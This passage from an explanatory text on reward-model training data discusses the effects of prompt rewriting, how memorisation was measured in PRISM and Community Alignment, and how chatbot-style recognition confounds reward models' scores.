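Rewriting prompts helped much more than the alternatives, at a cost of about $0.0026 per prompt for each round. But the gain depends on the setup. With Mistral 7B as the chatbot, the win rate rose only from 12.95% to 14.60%. In the main experiment, the same reward model, ArmoRM, chose the prompts to rewrite and labelled the results. When a different reward model supplied the labels, the win rate for Llama rose from 11.71% to 13.86%, so some of the original gain may have come from fitting what ArmoRM in particular scores highly.

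The rewriting caused the improvement through new responses and labels as well as new prompts. Lee and colleagues argue that prompts have their effect this way, because a muddled prompt limits the quality of even the best response and produces more failures that are too obvious to learn much from. They did not test whether the rewriting also improves reward models.

Repaired prompts could leave a gap in what a reward model learns. Suppose the tenant types "make this firmer" and forgets to paste in the letter. If a rewriter invented a letter, the dataset would gain a sensible comparison between two rewrites but lose a chance to teach the reward model that the best response to the original message is to ask for the letter. In a check by human readers, 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task, so more than a tenth did not.

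Rewriting prompts can also complicate their legal status. If GPT-4o rewrites them, OpenAI's limits on the use of its output apply to the new prompts, and the user who wrote the original may still have rights in any sentences left unchanged.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can get a training record right because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised something about that record. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two for PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on each dataset, each copy with a different selection of users. Every preference pair was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. The measure of memorisation, $M$, is the difference its presence made:

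$$M = \bar{p}_{\text{in}} - \bar{p}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that copies trained on the pair gave to the user's choice, and $\bar{p}_{\text{out}}$ is the average for the other copies. For example, if copies trained on a pair of letters gave the preferred letter an 85% chance of winning on average, and the other copies gave it 60%, then $M$ is 0.25.

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to recognise some chatbots' styles and score them highly, so they had to memorise the cases in which a usually popular chatbot lost. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, memorisation was high for users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users were recruited in the second round, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the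 models had learned something about that round. Education and recruitment round overlap too much for the data to fully separate their effects.

The reward models also generalised much better when the preferred response did what the user asked than when it refused. They usually chose compliant responses correctly without having seen the pair, but tended to need the pair in their training data to choose a refusal correctly. This result comes mainly from PRISM, since few pairs in Community Alignment contrast compliance with refusal. It suggests that a dataset needs refusals on a wide range of prompts, because reward models may not generalise from a few examples to new prompts.

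These models also memorised pairs most when the user had strongly preferred one response. Ideally, a model would learn rules for these obvious choices and memorise the close ones instead. For PRISM, the training method may be partly responsible, because it used the size of the user's preference.

Because the selection was random, $M$ is good evidence of what training on a user's records does. The evidence for what explains memorisation is weaker, because Verhoeven and colleagues tested only which features correlate with it, and those features explained only 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

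An experiment by He and colleagues offers some causal support for the finding about chatbots' styles. Half of the responses in their dataset came from the model they were training and half from other models. The trained chatbot averaged 29.39 when responses from either group could be preferred, 23.37 when its own were always preferred, and 15.88 when its own were always rejected. The researchers suspect that the chatbot learned to tell the two sources apart instead of judging quality. In the last case, DPO also makes the chatbot's own way of writing less likely, which can itself lower the score, so the result may not apply fully to reward models.

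Recognising a chatbot's style can raise a reward model's score on records held back from the same dataset, because the same chatbots appear there. It helps much less when a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. That chatbot might write eight versions of the tenant's letter, all in the same style, and the reward model has to pick the best one. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on chatbots and groups of users that don't appear in the training data.
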